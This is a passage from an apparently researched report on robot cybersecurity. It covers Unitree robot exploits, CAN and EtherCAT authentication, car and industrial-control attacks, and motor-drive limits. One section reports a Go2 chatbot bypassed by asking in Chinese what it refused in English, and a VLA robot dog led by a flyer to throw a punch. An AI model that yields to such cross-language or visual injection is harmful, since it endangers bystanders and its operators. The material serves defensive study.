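With the key, Laflamme could change the robot's Wi-Fi settings. He then gained root access to the computer that controls walking by exploiting a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. The flaw was in the code that handles Wi-Fi names and passwords, as it had been in UniPwn a year earlier. He also found a separate way in over the local network. The G1's chatbot accepted uploaded files without properly checking where it saved them, so an attacker could place a program in a folder where the robot would run it.

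Unitree handled this report much better. It added the missing ownership check to its cloud in July 2026, before Laflamme published, and paid him $5,000 for reporting the two attacks. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the check stopped the attack as he had demonstrated it, but someone whose account was linked to the robot, or who already had its key, could still use the remaining flaws. The flaws inside the robot needed new firmware, and as of 28 August, nobody had confirmed which version fixed them. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Laflamme later said that Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. The update reportedly blocks the attack, but he had not tested it.

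Laflamme also showed, using two robots in one room, that one compromised G1 could attack another. A test with two robots cannot show whether an attack would keep spreading, because each compromised robot would have to compromise more than one other on average. Whether that happens depends on how many G1s are within Bluetooth range of each other, how often they move and how many have the update.

### How one flaw reaches a whole fleet

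Suppose it takes an attacker c hours to extract a secret key from a robot and d hours to use it on each target. If all robots share the key, attacking n of them takes

c + n × d hours.

If each robot has its own, it takes

n × (c + d) hours.

If extracting a key takes 40 hours and using it takes 10 minutes, attacking 100 robots takes about 57 hours when they all share one key and about 4,017 hours when each has its own. Unique keys stop the attacker from reusing the extraction work, but they don't make any single robot harder to break into.

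Giving each robot its own key offers no protection if the cloud server fails to check who owns the robot. In UniBLEed, Unitree's server decrypted each key on request, so the attacker did not have to extract it. The attacker still had to come within Bluetooth range of at least one robot. When the cloud also relays commands, the attacker does not have to be near any robot.

A shared cloud can spread a flaw to every robot, but it also lets the manufacturer fix that flaw everywhere at once. Each Shark robot vacuum had its own certificate, but the permissions attached to it were too broad. The researcher who found the flaw, known as tokay0, took control of a second vacuum he had bought. He then watched one cloud region for 24 hours and saw replies for about 674,000 serial numbers that suggested those vacuums had the command feature. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., he did not hack those machines.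 SharkNinja, the manufacturer, corrected the permissions in its cloud in July 2026, and owners did not have to install anything.

TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Verge into Eiliko, a small companion robot made by Energize Lab. The researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active robot. He also rewrote the memory of a reporter's robot, which then began saying that the Earth was flat. Azdoufal said an attacker could do the same to all 68,000 robots at once, though he demonstrated it on only one. The company would not answer questions.

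A programmable controller in a factory may be safer than any of these robots, even with weaker protection, if it sits on an isolated network. An attacker has to get into the building or compromise a computer that someone connects to that network, then break in again at the next factory, even if it has an identical controller with the same default password. Maroochy's pumps fell between the two, since an attacker could reach them by radio from a parked car, but only in and around Maroochy.

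### Five remedies and how to test them

The maker should begin by giving each robot a unique key, because the other checks depend on telling robots apart reliably. The factory generates the key at random and stores it in a protected chip. The buyer's phone can read a separate setup code from a label inside the battery compartment, where a passer-by cannot see it.

Before the cloud releases a key, passes on a command or changes a robot's owner, it should check that the account making the request owns that robot. Claiming a robot should also require something that only a person beside it can do, such as pressing a button, and the robot should confirm this with its own key. Huang and colleagues recommend a similar proof based on a secret inside the device. If an ownership check has ever been missing, the maker should also replace the old keys. Unitree's new check, for example, does not invalidate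 a key that somebody obtained before July 2026.

Signed updates fix the weakness that AHA! described. The maker signs each update with a private key that never leaves its secure systems. The robot holds only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so extracting it does not help an attacker forge an update. The robot should also refuse older releases, because an attacker could otherwise install a correctly signed version that contains a known flaw.

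Secure boot repeats the check every time the robot starts. Permanent code in the processor verifies the first program, which verifies the next, and so on until the operating system is running. Without secure boot, an attacker at the Go2's USB port can write altered software directly into storage and avoid the update process. Secure boot does not stop an attack on a program already running, such as the buffer overflow in UniBLEed, but it makes lasting changes to the system software much harder.

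Network separation limits what an intruder can reach. In the example robot, a small gateway could sit between the Wi-Fi and the main computer. It would allow requests such as "fetch the tray" in and status reports out, and block everything else, including ROS 2 messages and joint commands. The gateway would not stop a Bluetooth attack, because the Bluetooth radio is inside the robot. For that reason, Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree owners in 2025 to turn off Bluetooth and use an isolated Wi-Fi network. He added that owners had to hack the robot "to secure it for real".

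| Remedy | What it costs | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unique key per robot | Secure key records for every robot, and a procedure for replacement circuit boards | A setup message recorded from one robot works on another |
| Proof of ownership | Staff to handle lost accounts and second-hand sales | A second account can claim the robot, command it or obtain its key |
| Signed updates | Guarding the signing key for as long as the robots are in use, and storage for a spare copy of the software in case an update fails | The robot installs an altered update with a recalculated checksum |
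| Secure boot | Circuit boards lost to mistakes in permanent settings, and less freedom for owners to repair or study the software | The robot starts normally with altered software in storage |
| Network separation | A gateway to buy and maintain, and the loss of some cloud functions | A laptop on the visitors' Wi-Fi gets a reply from the robot's internal programs |

Secure boot can also conflict with independent research. Mayoral-Vilches and Huang's team both examined software copied from their robots, and a locked robot would have made that work harder. It would also stop an owner from fixing a flaw that the maker ignores, and many flaws remain open. In the Robotic Hacking Community's database, only 127 of the 255 robot records (50%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of AI software records. A maker can reduce the conflict by giving researchers special development units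 and by promising to publish updates for a stated number of years.

The buyer of a finished robot can add only network separation and has to rely on the maker for the other four, but can ask for the results of the tests in the table. The first two tests need no special equipment beyond a second robot or account, and a laboratory with several robots could run them before putting any robot to work. Logging is also worth adding from the start, because the engineers at Maroochy could not tell sabotage from a bad installation until they had a record of the messages.

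### Are these flaws a bigger risk than the AI model?

Huang and colleagues concluded that "the dominant risks arise not from the model" but from the system around it. Nine of the ten flaws they found were in Bluetooth setup, network connections, the app, the cloud or the debug port. The tenth was in the Go2's chatbot, which refused inappropriate requests in English but answered equivalent ones in Chinese with insults and unsafe role-play.

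The count only weakly supports the conclusion. The team examined the surrounding system with many methods but tested the model only with prompts in different languages, so they were always likely to find more flaws outside the model. They did not measure how likely an attack on each flaw was or how much harm it would do. Their chatbot test produced bad language but no unsafe movement. They suggest that a similar prompt could affect movement in a robot whose conversation software also controls its body, but they did not demonstrate this on the Go2.

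Their argument about access is stronger. Someone who logs in to the Go2's operating system can command the robot without going through the chatbot, so training the model better would not help. UniPwn and UniBLEed support this, since neither depended on deceiving a model. When these researchers examined the Go2 and the G1, the simplest known ways to take full control exploited ordinary software flaws.

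The conclusion applies less easily to the example robot because its VLA determines its movements. Nobody had to break into a network to make the robot dog throw a punch when it saw a flyer, and none of the five remedies would have prevented it. As makers close the Bluetooth and cloud routes, attacks through the model will probably make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

Securing the surrounding system before testing the model still makes sense. Laflamme noted that an attacker with root access to a G1 could replace its AI models or disable collision detection. If someone can replace the model after the tests, the results may not apply to the software the robot is running.

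## Protecting the messages between a robot's computers and motors

An attacker who gets in through Bluetooth or the cloud, or who plugs a device into a service port, can often reach a robot's internal messages. The damage then depends on whether a motor drive can distinguish genuine commands from false ones, which it can't do on a standard CAN bus.

### What a CAN frame contains

Devices on a CAN bus send short messages called frames. A frame starts with an identifier, usually 11 bits long, that names the content of the message, such as "target for joint 3". The rest of the frame contains a few control bits, a length code, up to 8 bytes of data, a checksum and an end marker. Every device on the bus receives every frame and checks whether to act on it.

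The identifier also sets the priority. Two devices may start transmitting at the same moment, so each listens to the bus as it sends, and a 0 electrically overrides a 1. Suppose one identifier begins 010 and the other 011. At the third bit, the second device sends a 1, reads a 0 and stops, while the first continues without delay. The message with the lowest identifier always goes first, so engineers can guarantee that urgent messages arrive promptly by giving them low identifiers. An attacker can abuse this rule by flooding the bus with messages that have the lowest identifier. *ATHENA* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks in cars, lists this among the basic attacks on CAN.

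A CAN frame doesn't identify its sender. By convention only one device uses each identifier, but the hardware doesn't enforce this. As with Unitree's update files, an attacker can compute a correct checksum for any message. *can-train-and-test* (2023), which describes a collection of recorded car attacks, concludes that CAN has no integrity protection against an attacker. An attacker can also record a genuine frame and resend it without understanding its contents, and receivers will accept it. Receivers tend to act on the latest value, so a false frame sent just after the real one can override it.

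### How EtherCAT differs

On an EtherCAT network, only the main controller can start a message. The message passes through each drive in turn, and a dedicated chip in the drive reads the part meant for that drive and inserts a reply as the message goes by. The drive's software cannot change which part the chip handles. A compromised drive can therefore send false readings about itself but, unlike on CAN, it cannot command the drive next to it.

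Beckmann, Essler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Built-in Cybersecurity*, a white paper from the EtherCAT Technology Group, that this design already meets Security Level 2 of the industrial standard IEC 62443, which covers deliberate attackers without specialist skills. The certification company UL Solutions reached the same conclusion for three typical systems, although two of the white paper's authors work there. The main controller can also detect an added device by measuring how long a frame takes to pass along the network, accurate to well under 50 nanoseconds, and it can shut unused ports. Not every controller does either by default.

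None of this authenticates the commands. The main controller sends its frames through an ordinary Ethernet port, so a laptop connected in its place could send the same frames. *EtherCAT*, an article by the security consultancy SEQRED, warns that access to the cabling or an open port gives an attacker full control of the traffic. The design also assumes that the main controller is trustworthy, but in a robot this controller is often the computer with the Wi-Fi connection. The EtherCAT Technology Group is adding optional authenticated encryption, which will need new software but no new chips.

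Isolating the network matters as much for EtherCAT as for CAN. *An Implementation of SCADA Network Security Testbed* (2017) points out that EtherCAT messages can also travel inside ordinary internet traffic across several networks, and recommends keeping the EtherCAT network separate or monitoring its boundary. It also describes EtherCAT as vulnerable to flooding because of its strict timing. Beckmann and colleagues disagree about flooding, because EtherCAT chips discard non-EtherCAT frames and process the rest at full speed.

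### How cars exposed the problem

In *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues tested what an attacker could do from inside a real car's network. They could override the driver's control of the engine and brakes, and could apply or release individual brakes. Critics replied that an attacker who can reach the wiring could cut the brake lines instead.

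A year later, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues from the same group answered them in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, taking control of a car without touching its internal network directly. They got in through a mechanic's diagnostic equipment, an altered song on a CD, the hands-free Bluetooth system, and a phone call that played a crafted sound to the car's built-in modem. The CD player is the most instructive example because carmakers had connected entertainment systems to CAN for mundane reasons, such as playing warning chimes and installing updates. That connection gave the systems the same power to send commands as every other device on the bus.

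In 2015, Valasek and Miller remotely took control of some physical functions of an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee (*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, 2015). They disabled the transmission while a journalist was driving on a highway. According to the press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (2015), they could also disable the brakes and, at lower speeds, shut off the engine.

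eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* explains where they started. The Jeep's entertainment computer used a message service called D-Bus to pass requests between its programs. D-Bus can require authentication, but the Jeep's version didn't, and it ran with full rights over the computer. The two researchers needed further work to get from there to the CAN bus, which then accepted their messages as it would any others.

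CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, noted that some of these entertainment systems had accepted connections from the Sprint mobile network. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to update the software, and regulators later made carmakers responsible for managing such risks. The recall closed this route into the car, but CAN still had no way to check who sent a message.

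### The same weakness in ROS

The Jeep had two layers of unauthenticated messages, one between programs and one between devices. Many robots also have both layers, but use ROS instead of D-Bus between programs.

ROS 1, the original version of ROS, was built for quick prototyping, and its developers did not treat security as a priority, as *SROS2* (2022) acknowledges. Programs in ROS 1 find each other through a central program, which accepts whatever information they send without checking it. Anyone who can reach that program can publish a speed target or read the camera data, which is why the exposure of the MiR robots' ROS messages was so serious. Researchers wrote security add-ons for ROS 1, but *Securing Swarms* (2025) calls them too immature and poorly maintained to protect it adequately.

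ROS 2 can use the security features of DDS, and the SROS2 tools help developers set them up. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) describes three protections. Each program first proves its identity with a digital signature. A permissions file then determines which other programs that program may discover and which messages it may send or receive. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the messages or replaying old ones. On the example robot, the permissions could allow only the navigation program to publish wheel speeds, so that an intruder who took over the camera driver could falsify images but not drive the robot directly.

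All of this is optional, and Laflamme showed what can happen without it. He received a Unitree Go2 robot dog on 24 October 2025, and two days later he and another researcher found a flaw in the software that stores and runs simple actions programmed by the owner. The software accepted instructions over DDS without checking who sent them, and a single message could contain a whole program, which the robot ran with root access. As in their attack through the phone app, the researchers tied the program to a controller button, so it stayed on the robot and ran again each time someone pressed the button.

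Unitree then hid the message channel on the standard Go2 in version 1.1.11 but did not protect it. Laflamme's original attack stopped working, but the code behind the channel was unchanged, and he reached it through the app that same day. Unitree also confirmed that the DDS attack still worked on the EDU version, which it sells for research and teaching. Laflamme published the flaw in February 2026, when Unitree released patches in version 1.1.13, but the EDU version will probably keep the flaw because its users need access to DDS. DDS permissions would be a better solution for the EDU version, since they could give the owner's programs full access and block all others.

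### Attacks that work with DDS security switched on

Turning on DDS security makes an attack like Laflamme's much harder, but researchers have found several ways around it. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of threats to robot dogs, reports that in 2022 Deng and colleagues found three design flaws in SROS2 that let a program keep access it should no longer have. The survey also reports a 2025 demonstration of a supply-chain attack on SROS2, in which the attacker tampers with software before it reaches the robot.

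DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019), in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*, attacked DDS security from inside the computer. DDS security relies on a software library called OpenSSL for its cryptography and on a settings file that gives the location of its keys and certificates. They spied on the library with a hidden program and, in a second attack, altered the settings file. Both attacks worked because DDS security trusts the operating system and doesn't keep checking that the library and file are intact. An attacker with root access, like the one in UniPwn, could already do the same.

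The developers of SROS2 acknowledge that its complexity still leads to human error, for instance in distributing the permissions files. A permissions file that lets every program publish everything is easy to write and makes testing go smoothly, but it leaves authentication as the only barrier. A tester can check for this by starting a program that has a valid certificate but shouldn't control the wheels, sending wheel commands from it, and seeing whether the wheels respond.

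DDS programs can also have flaws. *Securing Swarms* mentions simulated attacks that flood a ROS 2 channel with messages, and permissions don't prevent a program from flooding a channel it is allowed to use.

DDS security takes processing time for every message. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* warns that this overhead matters most for control messages sent 100 to 1,000 times a second, and that it grows when the sender also has to confirm delivery. The overhead depends on the processor and the DDS product, so a builder has to measure it on the robot. On the example robot, where joint commands go over CAN, the builder could encrypt all ROS 2 traffic without adding load to the CAN bus.

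### Adding a tag to each CAN frame

A message authentication code is a short tag that proves a message came from someone who holds a secret key. The sender computes

tag = F(key, identifier, counter, data),

and the receiver, which has the same key, repeats the calculation and ignores the frame if the answers differ. The counter goes up with every message, so a recording of an old frame fails. AUTOSAR, the carmakers' software partnership, has a standard for this called Secure Onboard Communication.

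The difficulty is finding room for the tag. The example robot sends seven joint commands and receives seven replies 250 times a second. A full CAN frame has 64 bits of data and 47 bits for everything else, including the gap before the next frame. CAN also inserts an extra bit after five identical ones to keep the devices in step, which can add up to 24 more, for a maximum of 135. The load on the bus is then

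(7 + 7) × 250 × 135 = 472,500 bits per second,

or about 47% of a 1 Mbit/s bus. If every message needs a second frame for its tag, the load doubles to about 95%. In each 4-millisecond cycle the frames would take 3.78 milliseconds, leaving time for just one more frame. A burst of electrical noise that forced two retransmissions could make a command late.

The maker could avoid the second frame by shrinking the data. A 32-bit command, a 24-bit tag and the lowest 8 bits of the counter fit exactly into 64 bits, and the load stays at 47%. The receiver keeps track of the counter's higher bits. The command loses some precision, and the tag is short enough to guess.

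A 24-bit tag has 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible values. An attacker who sends a false command with a random tag 250 times a second will succeed on average after

16,777,216 / 250 ≈ 67,000 seconds,

which is about 19 hours. A 28-bit tag, which another AUTOSAR profile uses, would last 12 days. A 64-bit tag, the length that AUTOSAR's own specification describes as sufficient, would last more than 2 billion years, but it would fill the whole data field of a CAN frame.

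With a short tag, the drive has to limit failed attempts. If it stops accepting commands after 100 bad tags, an attacker's chance of guessing a valid one is about 1 in 168,000. A correct guess gets only one command accepted, and the next genuine command arrives within 4 milliseconds. But the limit also lets an attacker disable a joint by sending 100 bad tags, so the drive needs a safe way to stop when this happens.

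### Who should hold the keys

*Kicking CAN Down the Road* (2025) reviews 150 papers on CAN attacks and defences. Serag, Tang and colleagues concluded that "CAN is more securable than perceived". They consider the length of the frame a lesser problem than the keys used to check messages. In a car, many devices use the same message, such as the speed of a wheel. If they all share one key to check that message, any of them can also forge it. Giving each pair of devices its own key fixes this, but the sender may then have to send the same message several times.

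This problem is easier to solve in a robot arm, because each joint command has one recipient and each reply goes back to the main computer. Seven keys, one for each joint, are enough to stop a compromised drive from commanding its neighbours, and they don't add any frames. The problem remains for messages that several devices need, such as an emergency stop. Serag and colleagues describe one remedy, a monitor that holds a separate key for each sender and checks every frame. If a tag is wrong, the monitor corrupts the frame before it ends so that no device accepts it.

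Authentication tags do not stop an attacker from blocking the bus. Serag and colleagues found that 88 of the 107 papers proposing defences dealt mainly with false messages and only 5 with keeping the bus available. Authentication can let a joint reject a flood of false frames, but the flood still keeps real commands from reaching the joint.

### What CAN FD and CAN XL change

CAN FD is a newer version of CAN that carries up to 64 bytes in a frame and can send the data faster than the identifier. In *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness*, Krishnamoorthy and Nandha (2026) used the extra space to fit a full 128-bit authentication tag in each frame, along with 46 bytes of encrypted data and 2 bytes of the counter.

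The researchers tested the protection with engine commands on a real bus. A separate adapter, which had no key, recorded ten commands for 75% torque during simulated highway driving and replayed them while the car was supposed to be braking. The receiver acted on all ten without the protection, but with it rejected them and accepted all 32,978 genuine commands. Both ends of the link were on one chip, and the researchers tried altered frames only in simulation, so the result is weaker evidence about a bus with separate devices.

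The cryptography added about 1.3 microseconds per frame. The longer frame added far more time, occupying the bus for 385.5 microseconds instead of the 153.8 needed for a bare 8-byte command. On the example robot, 3,500 such frames a second would need 1.35 seconds of bus time every second, which is impossible.

A robot maker could do better by using a smaller frame and higher speeds. Eight bytes of data, a 2-byte counter and a 16-byte tag come to 26 bytes, and the next size that CAN FD allows is 32. With the identifier at 1 Mbit/s and the data at 5 Mbit/s, each frame takes at most about

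34 / 1 + 358 / 5 ≈ 106 microseconds,

where 34 and 358 are the numbers of bits sent at each speed. The 14 messages would then load the bus to about 37%, which is less than classic CAN needs without any tags. With the data at 2 Mbit/s the load would be about 75%. Every drive would need a CAN FD controller, because a classic one treats these frames as errors.

Each device must preserve its counter through a power cut, or an attacker could restart the robot and replay old commands. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha save a value ahead of the current count about once every 1,024 frames, and after a restart the device resumes from the saved value. A receiver that restarts alone may therefore reject up to 1,536 genuine frames, which at 250 frames a second would leave a joint without commands for about 6 seconds. Saving every 16 frames cuts the maximum loss to 24 frames, or about a tenth of a second, but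 with their memory layout, a joint running continuously would reach the memory's rated limit in about 19 days instead of 3.3 years. A robot maker could avoid this problem by using longer-lasting memory or having the main computer and the drive agree on a new starting point after each restart.

CAN XL carries up to 2,048 bytes in a frame. One frame could hold all seven commands, each with its own full-length tag, in less than a tenth of that space. CANsec, a security layer for CAN XL, is still in development. Serag and colleagues checked the draft with formal verification, a mathematical search for attacks that its rules would allow. CANsec protects against outsiders, but a compromised device that holds the group's key can impersonate the others. They found the same weakness in MACsec, the equivalent for Ethernet. They also expect most of CAN's other problems to carry over to CAN XL, including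 flooding, because devices share one channel and can still choose their own priority.

### Watching the timing

A maker who can't change the drives can add a monitor that looks for unusual traffic. The example robot sends each joint command every 4 milliseconds. If an attacker adds false commands at the same rate, the monitor counts 500 a second instead of the usual 250. The monitor adds no load to the bus and requires no changes to the existing devices.

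A more careful attacker first silences the real sender by exploiting CAN's error handling, then takes over its schedule. A device adds 8 to an error count each time a transmission fails and leaves the bus when the count passes 255, so an attacker can force it off by corrupting 32 transmissions in a row. Some monitors try to recognise the replacement by tiny differences in its clock, but Serag and colleagues cite attackers who evaded these monitors by carefully timing their transmissions. A compromised main computer is even harder to detect, because it can keep its normal schedule and change only the contents of its messages. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026) studies attacks like this, in which the frames keep a valid format and don't disturb normal traffic.

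False alarms can make a good detector unusable. The example robot's bus carries 12.6 million frames an hour. A monitor that wrongly flags one frame in a million will raise an alarm about every five minutes, and if each alarm stops the arm, the owner will soon switch the monitor off. Published error rates are often much higher. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha cite one replay filter that wrongly rejected 0.166% of genuine messages in simulation, which on this bus would be almost six a second. Another method, which judges a message by its context, detected 92% to 99% of replays. Error rates like these are acceptable for a log that an engineer reads later, but too high for a device that decides which commands reach a motor.

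### Where gateways help

A gateway, like the one proposed earlier for the example robot's Wi-Fi, needs no change to the devices on either side, but its rules can be wrong. *0 Days And Mitigations* (2019), a study of BMW cars, describes how researchers triggered diagnostic functions remotely by combining logic flaws in the central gateway, which accepted requests it should have blocked.

Engineers can also put a small guardian between each device and the bus. Serag and colleagues say this stops most attacks in both directions, including ones that tags can't prevent, but it requires extra hardware for every device. A cheaper design uses relays to disconnect the section of the bus the attack comes from. In an arm whose cable runs from joint to joint, that would also cut off every joint further along.

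The table shows how each defence would work on the example robot against three attackers.

| Defence | Device plugged into the CAN bus | Intruder on the Wi-Fi | Intruder with root access to the main computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the Wi-Fi and the main computer | No effect | Blocks ROS 2 messages and joint commands | No effect on commands to the joints |
| DDS authentication and permissions | No effect | Rejects programs without a valid certificate | Little effect, since the intruder can use the stored keys |
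| Tags on CAN frames, with one key per joint | Rejects false commands but can't stop flooding | No effect on ROS 2 messages | No effect, since the main computer holds all seven keys |
| Timing monitor on the CAN bus | Detects extra frames, but may miss a careful replacement | No effect on ROS 2 messages | Little effect if the intruder keeps to the normal schedule |

For a robot that people can reach only over a network, the gateway and DDS permissions should come first, because they need no new motor drives. Tags on the CAN bus matter more when strangers can reach a service port, or when the maker buys drives from several suppliers and can't vouch for all their software. An intruder with root access to the main computer can get past all four defences by sending correctly tagged commands at the right times, so the drives also need limits that the main computer cannot change.

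## Limiting what a compromised controller can do to the motors

The harm an intruder on the main computer can do depends on the limits in the motor drives and on how the robot behaves when commands arrive late or stop arriving.

### From a command to a force

On the example robot, the VLA chooses where the hand should go, and a trajectory planner turns that choice into a smooth series of joint angles. The joint controller computes the torque needed to reach each angle, and the motor drive supplies the current to produce it. Ignoring friction,

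joint torque = current × motor constant × gear ratio.

Suppose a motor produces 0.1 newton-metres of torque per ampere and drives the joint through a 50:1 gearbox (illustrative figures). If the drive never supplies more than 8 amperes, the joint's torque cannot exceed 40 newton-metres. A hand half a metre from the joint can then push steadily with at most 80 newtons, about the weight of 8 kg.

A torque limit alone allows high speeds. If the arm's moment of inertia about that joint is 1 kg·m², the same 40 newton-metres will accelerate the hand to 2 m/s in a tenth of a second. A speed limit of 1 radian per second would hold the hand to 0.5 m/s, with a sixteenth of the kinetic energy. A position limit can keep the arm from hitting the robot's own body, but not from hitting a person within its normal range. The drive therefore needs limits on torque, speed and position.

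Ma and colleagues point out that a pre-approved action can be safe in one physical situation and harmful in another. Fixed limits have the same weakness, since a speed that is fine in an empty room may be too high beside a person. A separate safety controller can switch to a lower limit when its own scanner detects someone nearby.

Each limit is only as secure as the place that holds it.

| Where the limit is | What an attacker needs to defeat it |
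|---|---|
| Planner or joint controller on the main computer | Root access to that computer |
| Drive settings that the main computer can change | The ability to send messages on the bus |
| Drive settings that only someone at the robot can unlock | Altered drive firmware, or time alone with the robot |
| Current-limited power supply or mechanical stop | Tools and time alone with the robot |

### Aurora and Stuxnet

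In March 2007 engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator in the Aurora test, using only commands to its circuit breaker. A generator has to turn in step with the grid before it connects. The engineers reprogrammed a protective relay, a device that disconnects the generator when something goes wrong, so that it repeatedly disconnected the machine, let it drift out of step and reconnected it. Each time, the grid wrenched the rotor back into step, and within minutes the generator was smoking and beyond use. The damage came from the timing of normal open and close commands, and the relay that should have prevented it could be reprogrammed.

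Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, caused damage at a working uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, Iran. It altered programmable controllers at the plant, where motor drives set the speed of the centrifuges. Analysts at the security company Symantec found that it raised the drives' output frequency from a normal level of about 1,064 hertz to 1,410 hertz, and at other times cut it to 2 hertz. The operators saw normal readings throughout, because their information came through the compromised system.

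A maximum speed that the controller could not change would have prevented it from running the centrifuges too fast, but not from slowing them down. Slowing a centrifuge can also damage it, since it passes through speeds at which it vibrates strongly. A speed sensor wired to a separate display would have revealed both changes.

Smaller motors can fail in similar ways. *Attacking Electric Motors for Fun and Profit* lists loss of control, worn parts, restricted torque, servo motors that turn too far, and fire.

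### An industrial arm with rewritable limits

In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017) studied a caged ABB arm that can carry 6 kg. Its main computer plans the movements, an axis computer runs the joint controllers, and a drive unit powers the motors. They found flaws that let them take over the main computer through the network, and described five kinds of attack. An attacker could change the control settings, falsify the calibration that gives each joint's true position, or rewrite the task. An attacker could also change the robot's operating state, or change the state shown to the operator without changing the real one.

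To test the first kind, the researchers halved one joint's proportional gain, which sets how strongly the motor responds to a position error. The arm still moved smoothly but strayed up to almost 2 mm from its normal path, which can be enough to ruin a machined part. Limits on speed and torque would not have prevented this, because a weaker response doesn't exceed them. The controller can defend against it by accepting only settings with a valid signature.

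They also altered the operator's handheld display to show manual mode with the motors off while the robot was in automatic mode with the motors on. A person who trusted the display might have walked up to a machine that could start at any moment.

The controller supervised speed and position, but Quarta and colleagues found that an attacker could bypass those checks by changing the main computer's software. They prepared settings for the most destructive attack, which would have forced the joints past their mechanical limits, but didn't carry it out. They showed the settings to a technician who operated the robot, and he confirmed that they would damage it. ABB fixed or mitigated all the flaws the team reported.

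The arm also had a safety board that could block the motors. It was made mostly of relays and fixed circuits, and users could not reprogram it. The researchers noted a shift towards safety functions in software, so boards like this may become less common. They found evidence that ABB's YuMi, an arm that works beside people without a cage, used software to switch between manual and automatic mode.

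Owners can weaken limits too. In the researchers' survey of 20 robot users, about 30% found the default safety measures too restrictive for some uses, and 60% had customised them. An engineer should therefore check the limits on the installed robot instead of relying on the maker's data sheet.

### Attacks before and after the safety check

The Raven II is a surgical research robot with two seven-jointed arms that a surgeon operates from a console. Its software computes motor commands 1,000 times a second, compares each one with a fixed limit, and sends it to a circuit board that passes it to the motors.

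In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) put malicious code between the software's safety check and the board that passes commands to the motors. The code replaced safe values after the software had approved them, and the board passed on the new values without checking them. The robot's arms jumped a few millimetres within a few milliseconds, which in a few cases broke the cables that move them. The robot went into emergency stop only after the arms had jumped.

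The malicious code added only about 2.3 microseconds to a 1,000-microsecond cycle, so it didn't disturb the robot's timing. A programmable controller would have applied the brakes if the software had stopped sending a regular "alive" signal. But the software kept sending the signal because the original commands had passed its checks.

Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, attacked the same kind of robot through the network link to the surgeon. They could take control because the robot accepted any packet that appeared newer than the surgeon's. But when their altered commands called for too much current, the robot limited the current and the arms moved more slowly. That limit worked because the false commands entered before it, whereas Alemzadeh's team changed the commands after the last check. The final limit should be as close to the motor as possible, after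 any software that an intruder on the main computer can alter.

The joint controller itself gives some protection. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that small false torques did not affect the arm's position unless they lasted more than 64 milliseconds, because the controller kept correcting the error. They also built a program that predicts the effect of each command before the motor receives it. The prediction took 0.011 milliseconds, and the program identified harmful commands with an average accuracy of 90%. This accuracy makes the program useful as an extra check but is too low for it to replace a fixed limit.

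### Radio interference with the motor's signal

Some attacks bypass the computers. Many small servo motors, such as those in grippers and model aircraft, receive commands as electrical pulses whose width sets the angle or speed, a method called pulse-width modulation (PWM). In *Physical-Layer Attacks Against Pulse Width Modulation-Controlled Actuators* (2022), Dayanıklı, Sinha and colleagues used electromagnetic interference to create false pulses in the wiring. They could block every actuator they tested and control servos from two manufacturers, Futaba and HiTec. In flight tests, the interference changed a drone's path.

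The example robot's arm is less exposed because its joints receive CAN messages, though its gripper might still use a PWM servo. A drive rejects a garbled CAN message when the checksum is wrong. Short, twisted and shielded cables pick up less interference, and Dayanıklı and colleagues suggest sending the commands as light instead. *Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems* (2022) describes a method, tried on two systems, that detects such attacks even when the transmitter is very powerful.

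### Limits on a robot that can fall

The attacks on Unitree's G1 and Go2 in 2025 and 2026 show that intruders can gain enough access to command the motors, which makes drive limits more important. The attacks don't establish which dangerous commands the joint drives would reject. Unitree designs its own drives, so an owner can't assume they have the certified limits of a factory drive.

Limits are also harder to choose for a robot with legs. Suppose a 35 kg humanoid stands on one bent leg with its knee 10 cm in front of its centre of mass. The knee needs about

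35 × 9.8 × 0.1 ≈ 34 newton-metres

just to hold still, and more to recover from a stumble. A torque limit low enough to protect a bystander from a kick could therefore make the robot fall on them. The maker might allow high torque in the legs but limit the arms more tightly, or allow high torque only for a fraction of a second.

### How delay makes a controller unstable

Late commands are most dangerous when the arm is swinging back and forth, because a late correction can push in the same direction as the swing and make it larger.

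Engineers measure how close a controller is to this point by its phase margin. They first find the crossover frequency, roughly the fastest oscillation that the controller can still correct effectively. The phase margin is the additional lag, in degrees of one oscillation, that would make the system unstable at that frequency. A delay uses up

360 × crossover frequency × delay

degrees of the margin. With a crossover of 10 Hz and a margin of 45 degrees, the system reaches instability after an extra delay of

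45 / (360 × 10) = 0.0125 seconds, or 12.5 milliseconds.

Delaying every command to the example robot's arm by three cycles, or 12 milliseconds, would use up 43 of those 45 degrees. A shorter delay would leave the arm stable but make it overshoot and wobble.

The risk from an attacker who can slow the bus depends on where the joint controller runs. If the main computer computes torques and sends them over CAN, bus delays become part of the control loop and can destabilise the joint. If it sends target angles and each drive computes its own torque, a late message delays the arm's movement but doesn't destabilise the joint, so this design is safer.

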